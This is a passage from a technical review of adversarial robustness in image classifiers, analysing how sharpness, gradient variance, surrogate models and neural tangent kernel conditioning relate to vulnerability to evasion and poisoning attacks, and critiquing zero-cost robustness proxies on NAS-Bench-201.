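| 60% | 49.5 | 56.1 | 24.5 | 31.9 |

Models trained on easy images were more robust in seven of the eight comparisons, but their ordinary accuracy was usually lower, by as much as 7 points. These comparisons used a very weak attack, limited to 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual size. The advantage also appeared at 8/255 when the models had adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was then 28.4 per cent with the easiest 5 per cent of images and 23.8 per cent with a random 5 per cent.

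Liu and colleagues also describe their high-value images as easy and representative, and blame the selection for the fragility of the resulting models. The results of Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the smaller quantity of data is a more likely cause, but the two scores may pick out different images, and comparing against a random set is different from comparing against a set of low-value images. An experiment with high- and low-value sets of equal size would help, but it would be hard to match the models' accuracy as well, since high-value images by definition improve accuracy more.

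Finally, Pang and colleagues changed the architecture and kept the data and training recipe fixed, while Liu and colleagues kept the architecture fixed within each comparison. Data alone can alter sharpness. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which stochastic gradient descent tends toward flatter or sharper solutions depending on how uneven the label noise is.

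Liu and colleagues' own figures suggest that the direction of the relationship may depend on whether one compares different architectures or models of the same architecture. They trained a ResNet-18 and a Swin on CIFAR-10 under seven conditions, and in every one the Swin was flatter but withstood fewer PGD steps. With the full training set, for example, the Swin had a sharpness of 0.013 and withstood 5.7 steps, while the ResNet had a sharpness of 0.025 and withstood 18.6. This matches the contour plots, where the flatter network was also more fragile. Within each architecture, however, the sharper model was usually more fragile. The comparison between architectures is harder to interpret because the Swin was less accurate in most conditions and had a different training recipe, and a fixed limit on the weight change may not mean the same thing in both networks.

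## What does gradient variance reveal about attacks?

Pang and colleagues attribute the vulnerability of networks found by architecture search to low gradient variance as well as smoothness. They argue that low variance helps both training and attackers who can only query the model, because it makes the attackers' gradient estimates more accurate. But training and query attacks depend on different kinds of variance, and attacks developed on the attacker's own model depend on a third kind.

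### Three quantities called variance

- Weight-gradient variance is how much the gradient with respect to the weights differs from one training example to the next. Pang and colleagues measured it in the victim, the model under attack.
- Query error is the expected squared distance between the input gradient at one image and an attacker's estimate of it. It depends on both the victim and the attacker's method.
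- Surrogate variance concerns the surrogate, a model that the attacker trains as a stand-in for the victim. It is how much the loss on an adversarial example differs between surrogates trained on different samples of data.

Low weight-gradient variance does not imply low query error. Suppose someone relabels half of the training images after training. This changes the weight gradients and, generally, their variance. But the network still gives the same answer to every query, so an attacker's estimate is as accurate as before.

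Gradient variance and vulnerability to attack could still be related in practice, because short weight gradients tend to come with short input gradients. Ma and Ying's inequality implies that the input gradient can be long only if the weight gradient is long, the first layer's weights are large or the input is small. If low variance reflects short weight gradients, however, this link should make the network harder to attack.

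### How an attacker estimates a gradient from queries

In the NES attack that Pang and colleagues used, each pair of queries around an image reveals the slope along one random direction, and the attacker averages the results. If the model's output is linear near the image, with gradient $g$ over $d$ input values, the expected squared error after $N$ pairs is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g - g\|^2 = \frac{d+1}{N}\,\|g\|^2$$

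A small colour image has 3,072 input values, and Pang and colleagues allowed 400 queries per step, or 200 pairs. The typical error in the gradient estimate is then almost four times as long as the true gradient. The cosine of the angle between the two gradients is about 0.25, compared with about 0.02 for a random direction. The attack can still make progress because the errors at successive steps partly cancel. Only more queries or fewer input values can reduce this error. Greater smoothness cannot, because the error occurs even when the output is linear and therefore perfectly smooth.

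Curvature and noisy answers add to the error. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (2019) analyses a simpler estimator, which compares the answer at the image with answers at random points around it. To come within a distance $r$ of the gradient of a slightly blurred version of the function, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to use

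$$N \ge \frac{3d}{\delta r^2}\left(3\|g\|^2 + \frac{L^2\sigma^2}{4}(d+2)(d+4) + \frac{4\nu^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

random points. Here $\sigma$ sets how far away the points lie, $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient in input space, and $\nu$ is the largest error in the model's answers, for instance from rounding. The blurring adds an error of its own, which according to *GRZO* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning language models without computing gradients, is at most about $L\sigma\sqrt d$.

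Smoothness therefore helps this attacker only when the answers contain errors. If the answers are exact, the attacker can place the points very close to the image, which makes the curvature term and the blurring negligible. If the answers are noisy, placing the points too close together makes the last term very large. At the best spacing, the last two terms add up to about $2Ld\nu$, so halving $L$ reduces the number of queries as much as halving the noise does.

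These formulas do not include weight-gradient variance. The length of the input gradient does matter, because a steep slope is easier to distinguish from noise than a gentle one. *Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for Zero-Order Stochastic Gradient Estimation* (2020) proves that any estimator using $T$ noisy queries has a worst-case error at least of order $\sqrt{d/T}$. This bound grows with the dimension $d$, and halving it takes four times as many queries.

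### A small variance may only mean small gradients

Raw variance is also a poor measure of how reliable gradients are. Suppose that four training examples give a weight the gradients 8, 9, 11 and 12. The average is 10 and the variance is 2.5. In another network, the same examples give 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2. The variance is now 0.025, a hundred times smaller, but the examples agree no better than before. A better measure of agreement is the signal-to-noise ratio

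$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\mathbb{E}[g]\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|g - \mathbb{E}[g]\|^2}$$

where $g$ is now the weight gradient on a random training example. The ratio is 40 in both networks.

Before training, the searched networks' gradient variance was more than a hundred times smaller than the hand-designed networks'. This could simply mean that the searched networks' gradients were a little over ten times shorter. The variance also depends on the number of weights, because it is a sum over all of them. If each weight's gradient varies equally, a network with ten times as many weights has ten times the variance.

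The signal-to-noise ratio would be more informative, and its inverse is the batch size at which the signal matches the noise. If the ratio is 0.01 for single examples, that batch size is 100. In ReLU networks, however, scaling one layer's weights up and the next layer's down to compensate leaves the function unchanged but makes the first layer's gradients shorter and the second's longer, which can change the overall ratio. Calculating the ratio separately for each layer avoids this.

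Without such a ratio, Pang and colleagues' measurements don't show that the searched networks had more reliable training gradients. Even if they did, predicting evasion would also require the length of the input gradient in the trained network.

### Which models are good for practising attacks?

An attacker who cannot query the victim freely can train a surrogate, make adversarial examples against it and hope that they also fool the victim. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive what this depends on. If the victim's loss is nearly linear and the perturbation has Euclidean length $\varepsilon$, following the surrogate's gradient raises the victim's loss by

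$$\Delta\ell = \varepsilon\,S\,R$$

$S$ is the length of the victim's input gradient. $R$, the gradient alignment, is the cosine of the angle between the victim's and surrogate's input gradients. With an alignment of 0.5, the transferred attack does half as much damage as a direct one. The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, so only its direction matters.

They also define the surrogate variance $V$ as the variance of the surrogate's loss at the attack point across different training sets. If $V$ is high, the attacker may have found a weakness that exists only because of the particular data in the surrogate's training set.

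$S$ describes the victim, $V$ the surrogate and $R$ the pair. The same property can have opposite effects in a victim and a surrogate. Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, using five learning algorithms. For each algorithm they trained a complex model and a simpler one with stronger regularisation, a penalty that discourages complicated functions. They trained the victims and surrogates on separate sets of 5,900 images. The table shows percentage error, averaged over ten repetitions. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and the perturbation limit was 1 for direct attacks and 2 for transferred attacks. The transfer figures are averages over 12 victims, including two random forests (collections of decision trees). Support vector machines (SVMs) separate classes with as wide a margin as possible, and the RBF version allows curved boundaries.

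| Learning algorithm | Direct attack, complex victim | Direct attack, simple victim | Transfer, complex surrogate | Transfer, simple surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 96 | 19 | 22 | 69 |
| Logistic regression | 89 | 60 | 31 | 51 |
| Ridge regression | 100 | 83 | 21 | 43 |
| RBF SVM | 17 | 10 | 57 | 68 |
| Neural network | 31 | 21 | 56 | 66 |

In every row, the simpler model was harder to attack directly and a better surrogate for attacking other models. It also had a smaller input gradient and lower surrogate variance. Low variance helped the attacker when it was a property of the surrogate, which is the attacker's own model.

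Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing $S$ or $V$ across learning algorithms, because the complex logistic regression model had the longest input gradients but was not the most vulnerable model. Searched and hand-designed networks use the same learning algorithm, so the warning may not fully apply to them, but their architectures differ from each other much more than two versions of one small network do.

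Gradient alignment can be compared across models, and it predicted transfer well. On the digits, its correlation was 0.91 with the ratio of transferred to direct error and 0.99 with the similarity of the perturbations. These figures cover 100 pairs drawn from the same ten types of model, so they are weaker evidence than 100 independent cases would be. An attacker can't calculate the alignment without access to the victim's gradient, although a defender can.

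The main findings held for Android malware, where the attacker could add up to 30 features to an app without removing any. The correlation between alignment and the error ratio was weaker, though, at 0.69. The random forests were much more robust here than on the digits, where transferred examples with a perturbation limit of 1 fooled them about half the time. A random forest has no useful gradient for an attacker to follow, so the digit result shows that a model can be vulnerable even when its own loss is no use to an attacker.

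### Transferred poisoning attacks

Demontis and colleagues applied the same three measures to poisoning. Here the gradient describes how changing a poisoned training example alters the trained model's loss on clean data. The attacks added as many as 125 poisoned images to a training set of 500. With 5 per cent poisoned data, a complex linear SVM's error rose from 4 to 30 per cent, while a simple one's rose from 4 to 6 per cent. Within each algorithm, models with longer gradients were again more vulnerable.

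Surrogate variance was much less useful. When 20 per cent of the data was poisoned, attacks made on complex linear SVMs caused an average error of 11 per cent in other models, compared with 6 per cent for attacks made on simple linear SVMs. For logistic and ridge regression, the simple surrogates worked better. The best surrogates generally had about the same level of regularisation as the victim. On a face recognition task, the surrogate's complexity made no significant difference.

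Gradient alignment was a weaker predictor for poisoning than for evasion. Its correlation with the ratio of transferred to direct error was only 0.31. The direct poisoning attacks covered linear models and RBF SVMs but not neural networks, for which an efficient attack of this kind was still an open problem.

### Why slightly robust surrogates work well

Adversarial training can make surrogates better for evasion, but only up to a point. The improvement fits the idea that simpler, smoother surrogates work better, since adversarial training makes the loss smoother in input space. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained surrogates on adversarial examples with perturbations of various sizes. Attacks transferred better from models trained with small perturbations than from ordinarily trained models, but transfer worsened as the perturbations grew larger.

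Zhang and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between smoothness and gradient similarity, which is the same cosine as Demontis and colleagues' alignment. They measured smoothness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the input. Small training perturbations lowered this eigenvalue sharply. Larger ones lowered it little further, while gradient similarity kept falling. They suggest that adversarial training shifts the data away from natural images, so the surrogate learns something different from a victim trained on natural images alone.

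The researchers tested this by changing the training data in other ways. Label smoothing, for example, spreads some of each label's probability over the other classes. It made the surrogates smoother but reduced the average cosine similarity between ResNet-18 and VGG-16 gradients from 0.141 to 0.047, and attacks transferred worse. CutMix, which pastes patches of one image into another, also lowered the similarity.

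They also tried penalties that leave the data unchanged, including some on the input gradient. Another method, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), minimises the highest loss among nearby weights, which favours flat regions of weight space. The table shows the percentage of attacks that transferred to a VGG-16 when each pixel could change by up to 8/255. The surrogates were ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50s on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

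| Surrogate's training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4 | 28.7 |
| Adversarial | 82.7 | 52.1 |
| Strong label smoothing | 46.8 | 9.1 |
| Strong CutMix | 15.7 | 8.9 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 93.2 | 62.5 |
| SAM | 94.1 | 58.7 |
| SAM with a penalty on the scores' input gradients | 96.6 | 76.6 |

SAM smoothed the loss in input space much less than the input penalties did. It still gave better surrogates than the input-gradient penalty in 11 of 12 untargeted comparisons on CIFAR-10, but worse ones in 11 of 12 on ImageNette. Its advantage on CIFAR-10 seems to come from gradient similarity, which it raised from 0.141 to 0.196 in the ResNet-18 and VGG-16 comparison. SAM's modest effect on input smoothness is further evidence that flatness in weight space carries over only weakly to input space.

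Across all the surrogates, smoothness and similarity together explained 77 to 92 per cent of the variation in transfer success on CIFAR-10, depending on the victim and the perturbation limit, and 69 to 85 per cent on ImageNette. Adding the surrogate's accuracy and the attack's success on the surrogate itself raised these figures by at most five percentage points. This is strong evidence that the two measures provide information that accuracy doesn't, although Zhang and colleagues calculated these figures on the same surrogates they used to fit the forecasts.

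How much each measure matters depends on the size of the perturbation. With VGG-16 as the victim on CIFAR-10, raising the perturbation limit from 4/255 to 16/255 increased smoothness's correlation with attack success from 0.61 to 0.77 and lowered similarity's from 0.92 to 0.82. Similarity describes whether the attack starts in the right direction, and smoothness describes how far that direction remains useful. The smoothness measured here is the surrogate's, so these results don't support the claim that a smoother victim is easier to attack.

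Cosine similarity may be less informative for robust models. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) notes that such models largely ignore many pixels, whose gradients are close to zero, while cosine similarity treats every pixel as an active contributor. The paper instead maps which pixels an attacker can use.

### Recent tests of gradient variance

Direct tests of whether weight-gradient variance predicts a network's vulnerability to attack are hard to find, even among papers from 2025 and 2026. No published study seems to rank networks by a normalised version of this variance and compare the ranking with attack results. Recent work on gradient noise mostly concerns input gradients.

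*The Scissors Effect* (2026) measures the consistency of a surrogate model's input gradient as the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradients at points within 1/255 of it. The aim is to predict when an attacker should average gradients over randomly resized copies of the image, which removes noise from an unstable gradient but disturbs a stable one. The paper's theory uses the ratio $\rho/(1+\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the signal-to-noise ratio. Estimates of $\rho/(1+\rho)$ in real models gave the correct prediction in only two of seven cases, so even a well-normalised measure can be hard to apply.

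The closest test of the hypothesis is *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which compares ordinary image classifiers with ones trained by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the network picks a class partly at random and gets a reward only if the class is correct. This randomness makes the weight updates noisier, and training took 2,000 epochs instead of 100. The table shows percentage accuracy for a six-layer network on CIFAR-10.

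| Attack | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 5.0 | 55.8 |
| AutoPGD | 15.4 | 16.7 |
| Square (uses no gradients) | 11.6 | 12.0 |
| Examples transferred from an ordinary network | 5.8 | 8.3 |

The network that was harder to train looks far more robust under PGD, but its advantage nearly disappears under the other attacks, so PGD's failure looks like gradient masking. The ordinary network did better under AutoPGD than under PGD, even though AutoPGD is normally the stronger attack. The perturbation limits therefore probably differed, and the figures are comparable within a row but not between rows.

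The comparison also depends on how variance is defined. When Zou and colleagues added small random changes to the images, the raw variance of the input gradient was higher in the ordinary network, but the variance of its direction was higher in the network trained by reinforcement learning. During the PGD attack, the cosine between successive gradients was about 0.8 for the ordinary network and −0.2 for the reinforcement-learning network. Directional variance was therefore consistent with the PGD results, while raw variance ranked the networks in the opposite order. Neither measure is very informative about the attacks to which the two networks were almost equally vulnerable.

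Reinforcement learning did seem to improve robustness when combined with adversarial training. Accuracy under AutoPGD was 36.3 per cent, compared with 24.9 for adversarial training alone, and accuracy under the Square attack was 32.4 per cent, compared with 19.6. Since the Square attack uses no gradients, masking is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Noisier training, much longer training and the different objective may each have contributed, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

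## Does neural tangent kernel conditioning predict robustness to adversarial inputs?

The condition number $\kappa$ of a classifier's neural tangent kernel would be a convenient early warning of vulnerability to attack. Developers can compute it before training and without labels, and unlike raw gradient variance, it doesn't change with the scale of the network's outputs. Theory also connects the kernel's eigenvalues to training speed and adversarial robustness. However, direct tests are scarce, partly because researchers trying to estimate the smallest eigenvalue have used substitutes that can move in the opposite direction.

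### How the smallest eigenvalue limits training speed

When a network trains on the squared error with very small steps, its outputs $f$ on the training data move towards the labels $y$ at the rate

$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\Theta\,(f - y)$$

If the kernel $\Theta$ stays constant, no part of the error shrinks more slowly than the smallest eigenvalue allows, which gives the bound

$$\|y - f_t\|^2 \le e^{-\lambda_{\min} t}\,\|y - f_0\|^2$$

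A larger $\lambda_{\min}$ therefore guarantees faster training at a given step size. But unlike $\kappa$, which Chen, Gong and Wang used to rank untrained architectures, $\lambda_{\min}$ also depends on the scale of the gradients.

A kernel for just two training inputs shows how this works. Suppose each input's weight gradient has length 1 and their inner product is $a$:

$$\Theta = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & a \\ a & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

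The eigenvalues are $1+a$, for changes that move both outputs in the same direction, and $1-a$, for changes that move them apart. Raising $a$ from 0 to 0.9 lowers the smallest eigenvalue from 1 to 0.1 and raises $\kappa$ from 1 to 19. It is then harder to train the network to give the two inputs different outputs, because almost any weight change affects both outputs in the same way.

Whether this slows training depends on the labels. If the outputs start at zero, the error shrinks at a rate of 1.9 when both inputs have the label 1, but at a rate of 0.1 when the labels are 1 and −1. $\kappa$ is 19 in both cases because it reflects the hardest possible labelling of the data, and the real labels may be much easier to learn.

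### What the infinite-width assumption provides

In a real network, the kernel changes as the weights move. With infinite width, suitable starting weights and small steps, it stays fixed, and the average output on any input $x$ has an exact formula:

$$f_t(x) = \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(I - e^{-\eta\,\Theta(X,X)\,t}\big)\,y$$

Here $X$ is the set of training inputs and $\eta$ is the step size. The formula lets us calculate, before training, what the network will output and how steeply that output will change with the input.

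*What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (Tsilivis and Kempe, 2022) used this slope to make adversarial examples without a trained model. Tsilivis and Kempe then trained wide two-layer networks with small learning rates on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs of cars and aeroplanes. The precomputed examples reduced accuracy about as much as attacks that used the networks' own gradients, and eventually drove it to zero. The attacker needed to know the architecture and the training data but not the weights.

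The kernel predicts vulnerability for networks close to this ideal. But the prediction requires the whole kernel, its slope with respect to the input, and the labels, whereas $\kappa$ is only the ratio of two eigenvalues.

Ordinary networks also depart from the ideal because they are narrower and take larger training steps. Tsilivis and Kempe tracked the kernel of a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10. During normal training, the kernel rotated considerably early on and then more slowly, and its size kept growing until late in training. Adversarial training changed it differently. A value of $\kappa$ computed at the start therefore describes a kernel that the trained network no longer has.

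### Robust features tend to have large eigenvalues

At the end of training, the infinite-width formula splits into one term per eigenvector $v_i$:

$$f^{(i)}(x) = \frac{1}{\lambda_i}\,\Theta(x,X)\,v_i v_i^{T} y$$

Tsilivis and Kempe treated each term as a feature and tested it as a classifier on its own, with and without a one-step attack. Features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust. Some had an obvious meaning, such as the image's dominant colour or its horizontal edges. Many others predicted the label well but failed under attack, and these looked like noise to people. The pattern was similar for fully connected and convolutional kernels and on both datasets.

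Networks learn the features with the largest eigenvalues first, so they tend to learn robust features before fragile ones. This suggests one way ease of training could cause vulnerability. With a step size of $1/\lambda_{\max}$ and a condition number of $\kappa$, a network has learned a fraction $1 - e^{-n/\kappa}$ of its slowest feature after $n$ steps. After 1,000 steps, that is practically all of it if $\kappa$ is 100, but about 10 per cent if $\kappa$ is 10,000. The better-conditioned network therefore relies more on fragile features after the same number of steps.

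The benefit of stopping early has some theoretical support. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, studied the problem of estimating an unknown function from $n$ noisy observations when an attacker can move each test input by a distance $r$. For functions of smoothness $s$ with $d$ inputs, the best error that any method can guarantee is of order

$$r^{2\min(1,s)} + n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$$

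More data reduces only the second term. An idealised infinite-width network achieves this rate if training stops at the right time. If it trains until it fits every noisy observation exactly, its adversarial error grows without bound as the amount of data increases.

The reason is simplest when the noise is normally distributed. A function that exactly fits the data reproduces the noise at every training point. As more data arrive, more of these points are close enough to any given test input for an attacker to reach, and the attacker can move the input to the one with the largest error. Hou and colleagues show that this can happen even to an estimator that fits the noise with spikes so narrow that its average error still tends to zero.

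But poor conditioning can make a fully trained network less robust. In the earlier example of two inputs with opposite labels, the output has to change by 2 between them. Their weight gradients are $\sqrt{2-2a}$ apart, which is 1.41 when $a$ is 0 and only 0.45 when $a$ is 0.9. In a fully connected network whose inputs all have the same length, inputs with similar weight gradients are also close together, so the output has to be steeper in the poorly conditioned case. Whether poor conditioning helps or harms robustness can thus depend on when training stops. Pang and colleagues trained their networks for 600 epochs, so a difference in how soon the networks learned fragile features is unlikely to explain their results.

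Tsilivis and Kempe tried to build a robust classifier by keeping only the features with large eigenvalues. They found that the robust features of a normally trained model were not enough to make a classifier both accurate and robust.

### A bound on robust error

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS under Adversarial Training*, derive a more direct connection between eigenvalues and robustness. For a wide network with $L$ layers and $N$ training examples labelled 1 or −1, their bound on the expected error under attack is roughly

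$$L\sqrt{\frac{y^{T}\tilde K^{-1} y}{N}} \;\le\; \frac{L}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(\tilde K)}}$$

The full bound includes constants, logarithmic factors and a further term that shrinks as $N$ grows. The kernel $\tilde K$ depends on the kind of training. After normal training, it is the neural tangent kernel of training inputs that an attacker has perturbed. After adversarial training, it is the kernel of inputs perturbed twice, with the second attack starting where the first one ended. For a mixture of the two, the bound uses a weighted combination of kernels. In every case, the attacks target the untrained network.

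If anything, this bound counts against the hypothesis, because a larger smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}$ both speeds up training and lowers the upper limit on the robust error. But the bound uses a different kernel from the one usually computed for architecture search, and it depends on $\lambda_{\min}$ rather than $\kappa$. It also cannot show that a network with a small $\lambda_{\min}$ is vulnerable, because it is only an upper limit.

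The bound is also unlikely to be much use as a numerical guarantee. The number of examples cancels out of the right-hand side because $y^Ty = N$. Since an error rate never exceeds 1, that side is informative only when $\lambda_{\min}$ is larger than about $L^2$, ignoring constants. The left-hand side can be much smaller because it depends on the labels. If $\tilde K$ is the two-by-two kernel with $a = 0.9$, then $y^{T}\tilde K^{-1}y$ is about 1.05 for matching labels and 20 for opposite ones, a difference that a measure computed without the labels can't reflect.

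### One gradient step is enough near the starting weights

The strongest theoretical support for a link between easy training and easy attack comes from work on lazy training, in which the weights stay close to their random starting values. Much of the theory that guarantees successful training assumes that training is lazy in this sense. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker can fool networks trained this way with a single gradient step.

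They consider two-layer ReLU networks of width $m$ whose inputs are $d$-dimensional unit vectors. Each neuron's weights stay within a distance of order $1/\sqrt m$ of their starting values. The output is then bounded by a constant, but its gradient with respect to the input has norm of order $\sqrt d$. A step of order $1/\sqrt d$ along the gradient is enough to change the output's sign, because the gradient hardly changes over such a short distance. Daniely and Mehalel's theorem, described earlier, gives perturbations of the same order for untrained convolutional networks.

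The result shows that, with high probability, all the networks in this region have a robust error of at least 90 per cent, whichever algorithm trained them. Even adversarial training leaves a network vulnerable if its weights stay this close to their initial values.

The formal conditions require a width of at least $d^{2.4}$ and at most a constant times $e^{d^{0.24}}$, where $d$ is the number of input values. For a small colour image, with $d = 3{,}072$, the lower limit is about 230 million neurons. If the constant is 1, the upper limit is about 960, so no network qualifies. Unless the constant is very large, both limits can be met only when $d$ is about 3 million or more. The experimental evidence is more relevant to ordinary networks. Wang and colleagues report that robust accuracy in trained two-layer networks fell sharply at perturbations of order $1/\sqrt d$, and that it rose when they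 let the weights move further from their initial values.

Part of the problem may be that random starting weights leave a trace in the trained network. In *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, Dohmatob and Bietti (2022) find that lazy training can worsen robustness when the starting weights have the wrong scale. They studied networks learning a quadratic function from unlimited data, and in some settings robustness could only get worse as test error fell.

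These results concern lazy training as a whole and provide little evidence about $\kappa$. Wang and colleagues' theorem holds for any training data, and so for any value of $\kappa$. If every network in the regime is vulnerable to perturbations of the same small size, a measure that varies within the regime can't separate robust networks from fragile ones at that size. The theorem also casts doubt on whether Wu and colleagues' bound is informative for perturbations this large, because both analyses rely on weights staying near their initial values, though they cover different networks. Hou and colleagues' more favourable result holds for a fixed number of inputs as the amount of data grows, and its constants may be large when there are many inputs.

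### Fifteen proxies and 6,466 architectures

The best data for testing such measures come from NAS-Bench-201, the collection in which Chen, Gong and Wang tested $\kappa$ against accuracy. Of its 15,625 designs, 6,466 are distinct. In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) attacked all 6,466 after normal training, on three datasets, using FGSM, PGD, AutoPGD and the Square attack with perturbation limits from 0.1/255 to 8/255.

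Among networks with the same number of weights, average accuracy under attack ranged from 20 to 41 per cent depending on architecture. Jung and colleagues also tested two measures of how a network responds to its input, one based on the size of the slope and the other on the largest curvature. Both correlated well with robustness to small perturbations but not to larger ones.

Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper (2023), in *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies*, combined these data with 15 zero-cost proxies. They trained a random forest on 80 per cent of the architectures to predict accuracy from all 15 proxies, then tested it on the rest. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in accuracy that the predictions explain, for attacks limited to 1/255. A negative value means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average. "One" refers to a forest that used only the most important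 proxy for that task.

| Dataset and proxies | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoPGD | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all 15 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10, one | 0.84 | 0.41 | −0.31 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100, all 15 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-100, one | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet16-120, all 15 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| ImageNet16-120, one | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.44 |

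With all 15 proxies, robustness was harder to predict than accuracy on every dataset and under every attack. On the CIFAR datasets, a single proxy was nearly useless for predicting robustness to PGD. The proxies also contain overlapping information. When Lukasik and colleagues removed the most important one and predicted clean and PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 together, $R^2$ fell only from 0.81 to 0.79.

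NTK conditioning was not among the 15 proxies that Lukasik and colleagues tested, so their study provides no evidence about $\kappa$ either way. They mention Chen, Gong and Wang's method only as related work. The proxies did include the size of the weight gradients, which is related to the kernel but doesn't measure its conditioning. Zhou and colleagues describe another of the proxies, NASWOT, as an analysis of NTK conditioning, but according to Lukasik and colleagues it compares which ReLUs are switched on for different inputs.

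This result is also weaker evidence for zero-cost prediction than the $R^2$ values suggest. The forest learned from about 5,200 networks that had already been trained and attacked. The fifteen proxy values may identify a design almost uniquely. If so, the forest could predict a design's robustness from nearly identical designs in the training set, regardless of what the proxies measure.

### Why normally trained networks are a poor test

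At a perturbation size of 1/255, many normally trained networks still classify a useful number of images correctly. At 8/255, PGD reduces almost all of them to near-zero accuracy, so their ranking depends on a few remaining images and on chance failures of the attack.

Ranking networks by accuracy under attack can place broken networks above working ones. A network that gives the same answer for every image scores 10 per cent on CIFAR-10 with or without an attack, so it outranks an accurate network whose score PGD has reduced to zero. NAS-Bench-201 contains such broken networks because one of its operations cuts a connection.

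Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by training all 6,466 architectures adversarially on three datasets, with three random seeds each, which took about 107,000 GPU hours. The best architecture kept 48.2 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The table uses Spearman's coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two sets of ranks, to show how well other results predicted the ranking by this measure.

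| Result used as the predictor | Correlation with PGD accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy after adversarial training | 0.985 |
| Clean accuracy after normal training | 0.970 |
| FGSM accuracy after normal training | 0.937 |
| PGD accuracy after normal training | 0.382 |

A normally trained network's clean accuracy thus predicts its architecture's robustness after adversarial training much better than its accuracy under PGD does. The correlations are high partly because the collection includes many poor designs that do badly on every test. Among the best architectures, the clean and robust rankings differ more.

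### Taking apart a proxy for robustness

Feng, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, present a score that uses the kernel to predict robustness before training:

$$R = -\,e^{\bar k\,t}\,\left\|\frac{\nabla_x \ell(x+hz) - \nabla_x \ell(x)}{h}\right\|$$

Here $\bar k$ is their estimate of the smallest NTK eigenvalue, $t$ is a constant set to 5 million, and $z$ is a unit vector built from the signs of the input gradient. A higher score is supposed to mean a more robust network.

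Feng and colleagues begin by applying the bound on training error to adversarial examples. The adversarial loss at the end of training is at most the adversarial loss at the start multiplied by $e^{-\hat\lambda_{\min}t}$, where $\hat\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel on adversarial examples. Computing either factor would require an attack, so they replace both.

They replace the starting loss with the largest curvature in input space, estimated from the difference between two gradients. To justify this, they assume that the gradient points along the most curved direction. They cite alignment figures from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after, but those figures are for trained networks, and the score uses untrained ones.

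The distance $h$ is also far too large to measure curvature near the image. It is set to 50, which changes each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image by about 0.9. If pixels run from 0 to 1, that is nearly their whole range and about 29 times the usual attack limit of 8/255. Values of $h$ from 0.5 to 5,000 all gave the same reported correlation between the score and robustness, so the score's success does not seem to depend on local curvature.

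The eigenvalue undergoes a stranger substitution. Feng and colleagues replace $-\hat\lambda_{\min}$ with $+\lambda_{\min}$, the smallest eigenvalue on clean images, because they believe that the two eigenvalues move in opposite directions. Their argument is that the sum of the eigenvalues is at least some number $c$, so that

$$\hat\lambda_{\min} = -\lambda_{\min} + c + \xi$$

for some $\xi \ge 0$. This doesn't establish a negative correlation, because $\xi$ can change from one network to the next. If $c$ is 1 and both eigenvalues are 1 in one network, 2 in another and 3 in a third, the equation holds with $\xi$ equal to 1, 3 and 5, and the eigenvalues rise together. For small perturbations they should usually do so, since the clean and adversarial kernels are then almost identical.

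Finally, Feng and colleagues compute the smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\min}$, as the mean of all the kernel's entries. The two-by-two kernel shows that this estimate can be far off. The table also includes the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), which Wu and colleagues use to estimate $\lambda_{\min}$.

| $a$ | Smallest eigenvalue | Condition number | Mean entry | Frobenius norm |
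|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 19 | 0.95 | 1.90 |

As $a$ increases, both estimates rise, but the quantity they are supposed to estimate falls by 90 per cent. In this example, the mean is exactly half the *largest* eigenvalue.

Each entry of the kernel is the inner product of two weight gradients, so the mean of all the entries is the squared length of the average gradient. It is large when the gradients are long or point in similar directions. The mean is therefore related to the signal-to-noise ratio discussed earlier, but it lacks the noise term, and it depends on the scale of the network as raw gradient variance does.

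### What the proxy predicted

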